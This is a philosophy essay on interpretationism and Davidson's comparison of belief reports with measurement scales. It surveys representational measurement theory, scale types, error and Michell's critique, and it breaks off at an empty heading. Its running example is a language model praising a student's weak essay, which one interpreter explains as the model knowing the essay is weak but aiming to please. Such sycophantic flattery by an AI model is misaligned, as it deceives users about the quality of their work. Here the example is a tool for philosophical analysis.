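# The measurement-theoretic view of propositional attitudes and disagreement among interpreters of AI

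## What it means for two interpreters of a model to disagree

A propositional attitude is a state such as a belief, a desire or a hope, which people report with a that-clause, as in "Galileo believes that the earth moves" or "Pia hopes that it will rain". According to the measurement-theoretic view, a philosophical account of such reports, saying what someone believes is much like giving a temperature in degrees. The number picks out a state of the air on a particular scale, and another scale would pick out the same state with a different number. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) suggested the comparison, and Robert Matthews later developed it into a theory. If this view is correct, two people could describe the same mind in sentences that look incompatible and both be right. The same could be true of people who ascribe different beliefs and goals to an AI model.

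Philosophers usually divide propositional attitudes into belief-like and desire-like ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief has to fit the world and is false if it doesn't, whereas a desire is unsatisfied until the world comes to fit it. People use the two together to predict one another. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has heard that she will be at the party, we can predict that Jay will stay away, but not from the desire or the belief alone. Similarly, a man who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry, thinks that umbrellas help and remembers where he left his.

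Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. According to Jerry Fodor, Galileo believes that the earth moves because his brain contains a representation with that meaning, and the representation plays the role of a belief in his thinking. On this realist view, whether he believes it is a fact about his internal state. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) compares the question to whether a person has a particular virus. Interpretationists hold instead that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it.

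Dennett's version rests on a method of prediction. The interpreter treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants given its beliefs. The method works on people nearly all the time. It also works on a chess computer, which we can predict will not take a knight by supposing it "knows" that the exchange would lose it a rook. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour the method predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. In *Interpretivism*, his name for views of this family, Alex Byrne formulates the idea as the claim that someone believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would ascribe that belief to her. The interpreter must start without knowing the subject's attitudes, or the formula is trivial.

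### Interpreting from scratch

Davidson described the interpreter's task in a thought experiment he called radical interpretation. An interpreter arrives among speakers of a language she does not know at all, and has to work out both what their words mean and what they believe from what they say and do. Suppose a speaker calls out "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past (the example comes from Davidson's mentor, W. V. Quine). He does so because of what the word means and what he believes about what is in front of him. The interpreter could infer either the meaning or the belief if she knew the other, but she starts out knowing neither.

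The interpreter starts from the principle of charity, assuming that the speaker is largely rational and largely right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into two assumptions. Coherence assumes that the speaker reasons logically, and correspondence assumes that he believes roughly what she would believe in his position, especially about things in plain view. So if he holds "Gavagai!" true when rabbits are nearby and not otherwise, she provisionally takes the sentence to be true if and only if a rabbit is in sight. She tests this interpretation on more of his speech and revises the beliefs and meanings she attributes to him in light of each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, she continues until the whole reaches some sort of equilibrium.

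Davidson thought that where an interpreter cannot find enough consistency in someone's behaviour, there is nothing to interpret. The word "charity" is therefore a little misleading, since he was not recommending kindness. The principle also allows her to ascribe mistakes. If what she knows of a speaker's history makes a false belief the more reasonable attribution, she should attribute the false belief.

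An interpretation assigns a speaker a complete set of beliefs, desires and meanings. The evidence bears only on the whole assignment, so an interpreter can change what she takes one sentence to mean and compensate by changing other parts of the assignment. Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation would always fit a speaker equally well, and he called this the indeterminacy of interpretation.

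### A model, an essay and two interpreters

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. It takes text divided into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program builds a reply by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the network again. Developers usually train models for chat products further, often on people's ratings of their replies. An interpreter can observe a model's outputs for as many prompts as she likes. If the developer exposes the token probabilities, she can also see how probable the alternatives were. If she has access to the network itself, she can record its internal activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and reply.

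Interpretationism suits such a subject because it doesn't require the subject to be made of anything in particular, or to be conscious. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) says roughly that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. This seems to fit how people ordinarily attribute beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical future AI that lives among people and forms what look like nuanced views about the American constitution and how to appease the in-laws. It suggests that most of us would feel strongly inclined to accept this AI as a believer, whatever its internal makeup.

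Interpretationists can still use evidence about a system's internal workings. Dennett and Davidson thought that an interpreter did not need it, but Byrne points out that if inner facts turn out to matter, the view can accommodate them by letting the ideal interpreter know them. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* goes further and admits every kind of evidence. We should not deny that bees perceive ultraviolet just because human eyes cannot detect it, and once we count optics as evidence, we have no principled reason to exclude any other kind. For AI systems, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes starting from the computational facts, such as the algorithm that the system is running, and working out its attitudes from them.

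Some philosophers think that any attempt to interpret a language model fails from the start. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the right intentions lay behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. An interpretationist will contest the claim about intentions. She holds that intentions are among the things a successful interpretation assigns, so no one can rule them out before trying to interpret the model.

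Suppose a student pastes an essay into a chat window and asks whether it is any good. The essay has no clear thesis and half its evidence is irrelevant, as any competent teacher would notice. The model replies that the essay is good.

Interpreter A explains the reply by saying that the model believes the essay is good and aims to report truly. Interpreter B says that the model believes the essay is weak and aims to please. They agree about what the words of the reply mean, so they disagree only about the model's beliefs and desires. On either account, a rational agent would give exactly this reply. Similarly, a president's sycophant may behave in every respect as if she thought him good and wise while believing the opposite.

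The principle of charity does not obviously favour either interpreter. B has the advantage of crediting the model with a true belief about the essay, while A credits it with a false one. But A credits the model with a more respectable aim. By Dennett's rules, a false belief needs a special history to explain how it arose, and so does a bizarre or detrimental desire. A must therefore explain how the model came to misjudge the essay, and B must explain how it came to put pleasing the student above telling him the truth. Both explanations are easy to find, since models make mistakes about prose and training on people's ratings may reward praise.

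### The relativism objection

A critic of interpretationism can put the case to use. The argument runs:

1. To believe something is to be correctly interpretable as believing it.
2. Two competent interpreters, with the same evidence and no slip in their reasoning, can differ over whether a subject believes it.
3. So the subject believes it on one correct interpretation and does not believe it on another, and there is no saying what the subject believes apart from a choice of interpreter.

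This conclusion looks bad because people ordinarily suppose that whether the model thought the essay was good is a question about the model, and here it is partly a question about A and B. Dennett himself noted that such a view makes questions about belief like questions about style or talent, which people naturally begin to answer by saying that it all depends on what you are interested in. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* quotes the philosopher Williams's complaint that truths about belief would hold "only relative to another's perspective". Williams also objects that the view is circular, because an interpreter's perspective consists partly of her own beliefs, which would in turn depend on somebody else's interpretation.

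The usual reply is to appeal to an ideal interpreter, as Byrne's formula does. An actual interpreter who departs from the ideal interpreter's judgement is mistaken, even if sincere. This deals with bias, haste and parochial interests. For example, if a human and a lion care about different things, the correct interpretation of the lion should follow the lion's interests rather than the human's. But appealing to an ideal interpreter helps less with the disagreement between A and B, since it may be that neither was hasty or biased.

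It is also unclear whether there is only one ideal interpreter. Byrne finds two in the literature. Dennett's flawlessly follows the tacit rules that ordinary people follow, while Davidson's works like a scientifically minded visitor to an utterly strange land. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that ordinary practice has no single set of rules either, because people ascribe beliefs under diverse standards that shift with context. He concludes that interpretationists should accept that what someone believes is sometimes indeterminate between one interpreter and another. Even a single set of rules, applied perfectly, may leave two interpretations tied, as Davidson and Dennett both thought. Byrne assumes for simplicity that there are no ties, which is a fair way to state the view but doesn't answer the objection.

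### Three diagnoses

How much damage the argument does depends on what sort of disagreement A and B are having.

A and B may not be disagreeing at all. Two descriptions are notational variants if they differ in form but state the same facts, as "32 degrees Fahrenheit" and "0 degrees Celsius" do. Davidson saw equally good interpretations this way. He thought what mattered was the pattern they all find in the speaker's behaviour, and by 1999, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was identifying meaning with the structure that competing interpretations share. For A's and B's accounts to be variants, some rule would have to translate everything in A's account into B's without losing any fact about the model. The second premise of the argument would then fail, because the interpreters would only have seemed to differ, and "relative to an interpreter" would be no more alarming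 than "relative to Celsius". But "Does the model believe that the essay is good?" would then be an incomplete question, like "Is it 30 outside?", which is hard to accept when A and B both speak English and both seem to mean the ordinary thing by "believes".

Many people will first think that one of the two is wrong. On this view, A and B hold rival hypotheses, and a single reply to a single student is too little evidence to choose between them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle which theory is true, though one may be. If so, the objection fails, because competent interpreters can be wrong, just as two careful doctors can differ over one cough. Fodor could say this whatever the evidence, since for him the answer lies in the model's internal representations whether or not anyone finds it. An interpretationist can say that A and B should look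 further, for example at what the model writes about other essays or to a student who announces that he hates his own draft. But Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn about them. If all the evidence supported A and B equally, he could not appeal to a hidden fact that made one of them right.

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that two interpreters can predict a person's behaviour equally well and still be in real conflict. In his example, Brown and Jones have interpretations of a woman called Ella that agree in outline but differ in detail, and they bet on what she will do. Each wins some of the bets, and neither finds a regularity in his losses that would help him improve. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Jones can attribute his failure to noise,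 with no more special pleading than Brown used when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concluded that there could be two different and equally real patterns in one person's behaviour, with no deeper fact to determine which one captures what she really believes. He thought Davidson's comparison with temperature scales was flawed because it leaves out this strong form of indeterminacy.

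If A and B stand as Brown and Jones do, the objection is largely correct, and an interpretationist has to accept it, though she can limit its force. Dennett did not think that every interpretation is acceptable. An interpretation fails if it can explain a fatal shot only by supposing that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil. Byrne adds that an ideal interpreter who faces a tie should report that it is indeterminate whether the subject has the belief, rather than pick a side, and that every other ideal interpreter should report the same. Ideal interpreters would then agree about the model, but there would be no plain yes or no answer about what it made of the essay.

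Two interpreters may disagree even when they make the same predictions, which makes it hard to use predictions to separate real conflicts from notational variants. Predictions do distinguish Brown and Jones, who bet differently, from two sound thermometers, which never support different bets. But in a footnote, Dennett describes two people who agree about everything a certain machine will do, yet take it to be running different programs and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says there is no answer to which program it is really running. A and B could end up in the same position. A thinks the praise of the essay is a mistake, B thinks the model is doing what it aims to do, and they could go on disagreeing even if both predicted every word of its next reply.

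## How measurement theory separates facts from notation

We know that "32 degrees Fahrenheit" and "0 degrees Celsius" state the same fact because a formula converts every reading on one scale into a reading on the other. Nobody has such a formula for A's and B's accounts of the model that praised the essay. Knowing why the temperature formula works, and which claims about temperature still hold after conversion, helps show what such a formula would have to do. The usual explanation is the representational theory of measurement, which the philosopher Patrick Suppes and several psychologists and mathematicians developed from the 1950s on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, it is still the most influential mathematical theory of measurement.

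### From rods to numbers

Suppose we have a pile of straight rods and no ruler. We can hold two rods side by side and see which sticks out, and we can lay two end to end to make a longer one. A relational structure is a set of things and the relations among them. The rods form an empirical relational structure, with the relations "is at least as long as" and "is as long as these two laid end to end". The positive numbers form a numerical relational structure, with the relations "greater than or equal to" and addition.

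To measure length is to assign numbers to the rods so that the relations among the numbers mirror those among the rods. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, give two conditions, where f(a) is the number assigned to rod a:

- f(a) ≥ f(b) if and only if a is at least as long as b;
- f(a and b end to end) = f(a) + f(b).

An assignment that meets both conditions is a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves the chosen relations. It can give two rods the same number, and should if they are equally long.

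Such an assignment exists only if the rods meet certain conditions. If rod a were longer than b, b longer than c, and c longer than a, no three numbers could represent their lengths, because the first number would have to be greater than itself. So "at least as long as" has to be transitive. The order in which we join rods must also make no difference to the total length, and if a is longer than b, then a joined to c must be longer than b joined to c. We can check these conditions by comparing and joining rods. The Archimedean condition also requires that enough copies of any rod, however short, will together be longer than any other rod. We cannot test this directly, because if the copies fall short, we might only need more of them.

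A representation theorem proves that a homomorphism exists if the conditions hold. The proof uses the same idea as a ruler. We choose a rod u, give it the number 1 and lay copies of it end to end. If rod a is longer than three copies and shorter than four, its number lies between 3 and 4. If ten copies of a, laid end to end, are longer than 34 copies of u and shorter than 35, the number for a lies between 3.4 and 3.5. With a hundred copies of a, we get another decimal place.

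Some representation theorems are easy to prove but of no interest. Suppes, in *Measurement theory and engineering*, notes that a trivial one is always available, since we can let the things measured represent themselves. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, add that some numerical structure will match any finite collection of things, provided we allow strange enough relations among the numbers. A theorem is interesting when it matches the things measured with a structure we already know how to reason with. Similarly, an interpreter can always find some assignment of beliefs that fits a speaker if she can choose the rules for assigning them as she goes.

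Nothing about the rods required us to choose u as the unit. A uniqueness theorem states how far two correct assignments can differ. Luce and Suppes give a short proof for a set of equal weights on a pan balance. If f and g are both correct, and f gives each weight the number 2 while g gives it 6, then a pile of n weights gets 2n from f and 6n from g, because both assignments must add. The numbers from g are three times those from f for every pile. We can therefore change only the unit. A change of scale that turns one correct assignment into another is called an admissible transformation.

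This result assumes that we use addition to represent joining rods end to end. We could use multiplication instead. Rods of 1, 2 and 3 metres might get the numbers 2, 4 and 8, and since 2 × 4 = 8, these numbers also represent the fact that the two shorter rods together match the longest. Two 1-metre rods in a line match the 2-metre rod, so the 2-metre rod's number is double the 1-metre rod's number on the ordinary scale and the square of it on the new scale. As Suppes and Zinnes point out, changing the numerical structure changes which transformations are admissible, even though the rods stay the same. So to tell whether two people's numbers conflict, we need to know which relations among the numbers each person is using.

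### Scale types and meaningful claims

The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by their admissible transformations in 1946. Suppes and Zinnes made the classification precise by tying it to the uniqueness theorem. These are the types that matter most here:

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Examples | What survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | Mohs scale of mineral hardness, Beaufort wind scale | order |
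| Interval | x' = ax + b, with a positive | Celsius and Fahrenheit, calendar dates | order and ratios of differences |
| Ratio | x' = ax, with a positive | length, mass, temperature in kelvins | order, ratios of differences and ratios |
| Absolute | none except x' = x | counting | everything |

A scale carries more information when it allows fewer transformations. Economists' scales of utility, or strength of preference, are usually interval scales. Davidson knew this classification well because he had worked with Suppes on decision-making experiments in the 1950s. Suppes and Zinnes credit him with naming another type, the difference scale, which allows only the addition of a constant.

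Measurement theorists call a numerical claim meaningful if and only if every admissible transformation preserves its truth value. Anything that all these transformations preserve is an invariant.

Three days have temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius, or 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The claim that the second day was twice as hot as the first is true in Celsius, where 20/10 = 2, but false in Fahrenheit, where 68/50 = 1.36. The claim that the temperature rose twice as much from the first day to the third as from the first to the second is true on both scales, since the ratio is 20/10 = 2 in Celsius and 36/18 = 2 in Fahrenheit.

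Algebra shows why the ratio of two temperature differences stays the same when we change scales. If we replace x by ax + b and y by ay + b, the difference between them becomes a(x − y). The b cancels when we subtract, and the a cancels when we divide one difference by another. If we divide one temperature by another instead, we get (ax + b)/(ay + b), and the b does not cancel.

We can sometimes add temperatures as well as subtract them. Suppes and Zinnes conclude that whether an operation is allowed depends on the whole statement in which it occurs. The statement that the first two days' temperatures add up to the third's is true in Celsius, where 10 + 20 = 30, but false in Fahrenheit, where 50 + 68 is 118, not 86. The statement that the second day's temperature is the average of the other two is true on both scales, even though finding an average requires addition.

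"Meaningless" is a technical term here, and a speaker can make a meaningless statement meaningful by naming the scale. "The Celsius reading was twice as high" is plainly true, but it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. Suppes and Zinnes say that if the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would distinguish Fahrenheit from centigrade, which is obviously absurd.

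Which statements count as meaningful can also change as we learn more. Physicists discovered that temperature has an absolute zero, at about −273 degrees Celsius. If we include that fact in the empirical structure, the origin is no longer arbitrary and ratios of temperatures are meaningful. We can then say that the second day was about 3.5 per cent hotter than the first. Two descriptions are therefore notational variants only relative to a set of facts that both are meant to capture, and we may have reason to prefer one of them once we learn new facts.

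The same reasoning gives a test for disagreement. Two people might record the temperature on these three days with thermometers whose scales have no labels. If one writes down 10, 20 and 30, and the other 50, 68 and 86, they may agree completely, since x' = 1.8x + 32 turns each of the first person's figures into the second's. If the second person had written 50, 68 and 90, no formula of the form x' = ax + b would work, because the first two readings require a to be 1.8 and b to be 32, which turns 30 into 86. The two people would then disagree about the weather, since one would think that the temperature rose equally from day to day and the other that the second rise was larger.

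If they had stopped after two days, they could have disagreed only about which day was warmer, since an admissible transformation can turn any pair of rising figures into any other. An interval scale leaves the origin and the unit open, and the first two readings fix both. Likewise, a comparison between A and B that covers a single reply may leave so much room for adjustment that we can't tell whether they disagree.

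### Maps and other measures that are not numbers

A measuring structure can consist of things other than numbers, and the standard example is a map. Towns stand in spatial relations. For example, one town may lie between two others, or two towns may be as far apart as another two. Dots on paper stand in the same relations, and a good map pairs the towns with the dots so that the relations match. We can then learn about the towns by looking at the dots, just as we learn about rods by doing sums.

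Maps have their own admissible transformations. We can turn a map upside down, slide it across the table or print it at twice the size, and it will represent the same towns equally well, provided that we adjust the compass and the scale bar. These changes don't affect whether York lies between Leeds and Scarborough, but they can change whether York is near the top of the sheet. *Measurement problems of theory and application* describes classical geometry in the same way, as a structure of points with the relations of betweenness and equal distance, whose representation in coordinates is unique up to the movements that preserve distances.

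Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, discusses an example closer to belief reports. The mathematician Reinhard Niederée proposed measuring a rod by a set of formulas instead of a number. We choose a reference rod and collect every true statement that compares multiples of the new rod with multiples of the reference rod, such as "three of these are longer than seven of the reference rod". This collection is the new rod's measure, and it contains the same information as a number because each comparison places the rod above or below some fraction of the reference rod's length. So even length has a scale whose values are something like sentences.

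Rizza also shows that people can encode facts and recover them without using a homomorphism. For example, someone can send the positions of three islands in a patch of sea as a string of thirty-five 0s and 1s. The string doesn't look like the sea, but a receiver who knows to arrange it in five rows of seven and read each 1 as an island can work out where the islands are.

### Representational artefacts

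A measuring structure usually contains more than we need. The Mohs scale numbers minerals from 1 to 10 according to which scratches which. The numbers 8, 9 and 10 are evenly spaced, but this doesn't show that the minerals are evenly spaced in hardness, because a scratch test gives only their order. The even spacing is a representational artefact, a feature of the scale that corresponds to nothing in the thing measured. The same thing happens when people rate how strongly they agree with a statement from 1 to 7. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we have no initial reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 marks the same increase in strength of opinion as the step from 6 to 7.

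We can identify many artefacts of notation by checking whether a feature of the numbers survives a switch to another scale that records the same information. The Mohs scale numbers its three hardest minerals 8, 9 and 10, but we could renumber them 8, 20 and 21 without losing any information about which minerals scratch which, so the even spacing cannot be a fact about the minerals. Celsius's zero is also an artefact, because the Fahrenheit scale records the same information about temperature with its zero at a different point.

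But some artefacts appear on every admissible scale. Suppose our pile contains exactly twelve rods of different lengths. There is always another number between the numbers for any two rods, whether we measure in metres or inches. It doesn't follow that the pile contains a rod of every intermediate length. The extra numbers come from the number line, which we chose for convenience. Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that invariance may be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness. We can detect such an artefact only by comparing the measuring structure with what it measures, not by comparing scales with one another.

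A rich measuring structure can also rule things out without anyone noticing. Rizza reports a theorem by Theodore Alper and Louis Narens about attributes whose values are ordered like the real numbers, with no value special. If a finite number of choices fixes a scale for such an attribute, two choices are always enough. This limit disappears if the values are ordered like the fractions. A scientist who assumes the real numbers out of habit may therefore mistake a consequence of that assumption for a fact about her attribute.

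### Does the theory presuppose what it should explain?

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has been the theory's most persistent critic. He objects partly because he holds that a number such as 2.5 is a ratio between quantities. If one rod is 2.5 times as long as another, the number is already there in the rods, and we estimate it by measuring them. On this view, describing a mapping from rods to numbers does not explain measurement, since the mapping is possible only because length is already quantitative.

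The other part of the objection is about psychology. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building procedures to estimate it. Psychologists who claim to measure an attribute are committed to both. Stevens had defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, which let psychologists build tests without showing that the attribute was quantitative. Michell later called psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, a "pathology of science" for this reason. Michell (2020), in *Representational measurement theory*, says that Stevens used the representational theory to rubber-stamp psychology's wish to count as a quantitative science.

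It seems unfair to blame Suppes's version of the theory for this. Stevens counted any consistent rule for assigning numbers as measurement, while Suppes and his colleagues required the things measured to meet conditions that they might fail. Suppes and Zinnes themselves complain about instruments, such as mental tests and questionnaires, whose readings correspond to no known scale. In a review of Michell's work, Shalizi says that the representational theory makes the validity of a form of measurement a scientific problem, and that psychologists have conspicuously failed to take it up.

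Researchers can run such tests even where nothing resembles laying rods end to end. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey published conjoint measurement, a method for studying the joint effect of two factors. For example, how much someone wants a reward depends on its size and on how long she has to wait. If the two contributions add, a person who prefers the larger of two rewards when both come tomorrow must also prefer it when both come next month. Another condition concerns how differences in size trade off against differences in delay. If the choices meet these conditions and a few more technical ones, both factors have interval scales. If they do not, the additive theory is false.

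Michell's point about numbers is harder to settle, but a defender can accept most of it. A mapping needs something to map from, so the structure has to be in the world already. The philosophers Brent Mundy and Chris Swoyer keep the theory's axioms but apply them to lengths themselves rather than to particular rods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jo Wolff goes further and says that a quantitative attribute is a certain kind of relational structure, with no special connection to numbers. If so, the representational theory correctly describes how notation relates to fact, though it doesn't explain where the facts come from. Likewise, even if an interpretation of a person's propositional attitudes is consistent and convenient, somebody still has to show that the person's states have the structure it assigns to them.

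### Error

The condition that f(a) ≥ f(b) if and only if a is at least as long as b allows no mistakes, but real comparisons often contain them. Suppose that I can't see differences of less than half a millimetre, and I compare rods of 100, 100.4 and 100.8 millimetres. The first seems to match the second and the second seems to match the third, but the third looks longer than the first. No assignment of numbers can satisfy the condition for these results, because if f(a) = f(b) and f(b) = f(c), then f(a) = f(c). The limits of my eyesight thus prevent the theorem from applying to these comparisons.

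According to Leighton's review of *Measuring the Mind*, the book's author, the psychologist Denny Borsboom, argues that measurement theory, read literally, has no clear way to incorporate error. Borsboom prefers latent variable models, which assume that an unobserved attribute causes people's answers with a certain probability.

One reply is that measurement theory can leave error to other accounts of measurement. *Beyond the metrological viewpoint* (2020) argues that the theory does not generally aim to describe measurement procedures, even in idealised form. Similarly, *Psychometrics versus Representational Theory of Measurement* treats the two approaches as partial accounts of different aspects of measurement, which can be combined. Specialists in physical measurement already divide the work this way, distinguishing an instrument's readings from the outcome they infer, such as "20 ± 1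 grams with a probability of 68%". The structure we map into the numbers would then be that of the outcomes, after we have corrected the readings.

Theorists have also tried to deal with error inside the theory. We can let rods that look equal have different numbers, as long as the numbers differ by less than some threshold. This removes the problem with my three rods. Suppes and Zinnes suggest accepting scales that are only approximately of a standard type. In one of their examples, we have three objects and know only which gaps between them are larger. If the first two have the numbers 1 and 1.5, and the gap between the second and third is larger, the third can have any number above 2. With twenty or more objects, reasonably spread out, the comparisons leave much less freedom in choosing the numbers. So even where a theorem establishes an interval scale, a small set of data can leave far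 more freedom than such a scale allows.

Errors in behaviour are harder to handle. Luce and Suppes describe how the psychologist L. L. Thurstone assumed in 1927 that the same sound affects a listener slightly differently each time. We can then infer how far apart two sounds' average effects are from how often she judges one louder than the other, but only if we assume something about the shape of the variation.

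Psychometricians rely on a similar assumption. In the Rasch model, a simple model for scoring tests, the logarithm of the odds that a person answers a question correctly equals her ability minus the question's difficulty. Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell that such models do test whether an attribute is quantitative, because a model that assumes it is may fail to fit people's answers. Michell (2004) responded that these claims to measure depend entirely on the models' weakest part, the hypothesis that the errors have a particular distribution.

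A small calculation illustrates his worry. Suppose a student answers four kinds of question correctly 50, 73, 88 and 95 per cent of the time. According to the Rasch model, the questions get easier in three equal steps of 1. If we assume instead that the variation follows a normal curve, as Thurstone did, the steps are about 0.62, 0.56 and 0.49. Her success rates fit both assumptions perfectly. Whether the differences in difficulty are equal, which an interval scale ought to record, therefore depends on what we assume about her mistakes.

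The variation may depend on the experiment as well as the sound. Luce and Suppes report that a sound's effect appears to vary about three times as much when listeners have to identify it from about seven possibilities as when there are only two.

An interpreter has no independent way to check whether a piece of behaviour was a slip, whereas we can check a ruler against a better one or calculate how much it expands in the heat. If a man prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, but one morning takes juice over tea, the interpreter can say that his preferences have no consistent order, that they changed overnight, or that he reached for the wrong glass. Her choice depends on what else she thinks he believes and wants. A and B already disagree about whether the praise was a mistake, so they cannot first agree on which replies to discard as errors and then compare their interpretations.

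## Davidson's comparison of belief attribution with measuring temperature

Davidson worked on measurement before he worked on language. When he moved to Stanford in 1951, he had written a dissertation on Plato but had no philosophical project of his own. He joined Suppes and the logician McKinsey in research on decisions and measurement, which led to a 1957 book on experiments in decision-making, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

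In *Davidson*, Lepore and Ludwig say that Davidson took two lessons from this research. The first is that a few formal conditions on simple concepts can define a rich structure, as the conditions on comparing and joining rods do for length. The second is that we learn nothing about the world from a formal theory until someone applies it to data. For example, the axioms for "at least as long as" are about rods only once we have decided what counts as finding one rod at least as long as another.

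In 1954 the logician Alfred Tarski heard Davidson give a talk at Berkeley and handed him an article on truth. Tarski had shown how to use a finite list of rules to define truth for a formal language. From these rules we can prove, for every sentence of the language, a statement of when it is true. For French, one such statement would be that "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson later said he might not have appreciated Tarski's work if he hadn't already done "that stuff on decision theory". He turned Tarski's kind of definition into an empirical theory about a speaker. The interpreter proposes a set of rules and tests them against the sentences the speaker holds true, much as a psychologist tests a theory of decision against people's choices.

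### The same preferences in different numbers

According to decision theory, what a person chooses depends on how much she values the possible outcomes and how probable she thinks they are. A psychologist sees only the choices and works out the values and probabilities together from them. According to Ellis's *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson proposed in "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974) treating beliefs and meanings in the same way, as parts of a single theory that we build to make sense of what someone says and does.

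The essay also gives a numerical example, which Pietroski (1994) quotes in *A Defense of Derangement*. Davidson says that if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 correctly represent how much someone values three alternatives, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well. The formula u' = 15u − 32 converts the first set of numbers into the second.

Suppose the alternatives are a pen, a book and a lamp, in rising order of value. We offer the person a choice between the book and a gamble that gives her the lamp with probability p and the pen otherwise. On the first set of numbers, the gamble is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, which is more than the book's 2 whenever p is greater than one half. On the second set, the gamble is worth 13p − 17(1 − p), or 30p − 17, which is more than the book's −2 under the same condition. Both sets predict the same choice for every gamble we could offer her.

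The ratios and signs of the numbers do change. In the first set the lamp has three times the value of the pen, and in the second the pen and the book have negative values, as if she would pay to avoid them. Neither feature represents any fact about her, because utility here is measured on an interval scale.

But we can't choose just any three rising numbers. If someone else assigns her the values 1, 2 and 4, the gamble is worth 1 + 3p, and she should take it whenever p is greater than one third. If she is offered a 40 per cent chance of the lamp, the first two sets predict that she will keep the book, and the third that she will gamble. So 1, 2, 4 is a rival claim about her preferences, even though it ranks the alternatives in the same order.

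Davidson concluded from the example that, in general, if several ways of stating the facts are still open once all the evidence is in, the differences between them were never significant. "Indeterminacy of this kind cannot be of genuine concern," he wrote. This is clearly right about the temperature numbers, since converting them from one scale to another doesn't change any choice based on them.

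Davidson and Suppes later disagreed about whether we can measure preferences without interpreting speech. Davidson held that the standard tests of decision theory all rely on language, so we do not properly understand what someone has chosen unless we understand how she talks about it. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, replied that experimental tests of the theory require no interpretation of speech. He agreed that adding a theory of communication would improve decision theory, but said that one could suggest similar improvements to almost any theory in physics. He also saw little difference in status between inferring the structure of someone's beliefs and inferring how radioactive atoms decay, since we observe neither directly. If Davidson was right, a psychologist who assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 has already interpreted her subject, and any uncertainty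 in that interpretation carries over to the numbers.

### Sentences in place of numbers

Davidson worked out the comparison in essays collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). The fullest account, in "What Is Present to the Mind?" (1989), begins with weights. In the time of William I, a pound weighed the same as 12 ounces, an ounce the same as 20 pennies, and a penny the same as 32 grains of wheat from the middle of the ear. So a pound weighed the same as 7,680 grains. We could report every fact about weight by comparing things in this way, but it would be tedious, and that is the only reason we use numbers. The numbers are not parts of the things we weigh, and we need not suppose that weights exist as objects in addition to the heavy things and the numbers.

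In a belief report, the believer's state corresponds to the weight, and the speaker's own sentences correspond to the numbers. When I say "Paul believes that the Koh-i-noor diamond is one of the crown jewels", I use one of my own sentences to pick out a state of Paul's.

Sentences can do this because they stand in the same sorts of relations as beliefs. "Everything is white" entails "Snow is white", and the belief that everything is white likewise entails that snow is white. One sentence can be evidence for another, as "The street is wet" is for "It has rained", and one belief can be evidence for another in the same way. The sentence "Snow is white" is true in exactly the same circumstances as the belief that snow is white. We also have at least as many sentences as beliefs we can tell apart.

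As with numbers, only some features of a sentence matter. Its truth value isn't enough, because any true sentence could then be used to report any true belief. Its spelling and grammar aren't enough either, since the same string of words can mean different things in different languages. Davidson therefore preferred the utterance, a particular act of speaking with a speaker, a language and a time. He read the "that" in a belief report as pointing to the utterance that follows it. On this reading, when I report Paul's belief, I say roughly that Paul believes what I would believe if I sincerely asserted what I am about to say, and then I say it. A French speaker reporting the same state will produce a different utterance, just as a jeweller may give a diamond's weight in carats and a grocer in ounces.

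We learn little about the air from a single number unless we know where it lies on a scale. Davidson made a similar point about sentences in "Reality Without Reference" (1977). Rogonyan's *Measuring the Mental* (2016) quotes his remark that we interpret a sentence by giving it a location in the pattern of sentences that make up the language. Two theories of a speaker's language may give a sentence different truth conditions but the same role in that pattern.

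Davidson's requirement that a speaker be fairly consistent has a counterpart in measurement. Rogonyan points out that if "heavier than" turned out not to be transitive for some collection of things, we would conclude that we were not measuring weight, rather than that one reading was wrong.

"Indeterminism and Antirealism", which Davidson read at a conference in 1992 and published in 1997, adds the stronger claim that our sentences are the only measure we have of the mental. His claim allows that other people can think things I can't, but if no sentence of mine could capture a thought, I can't say what it is.

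### What the believer need not know

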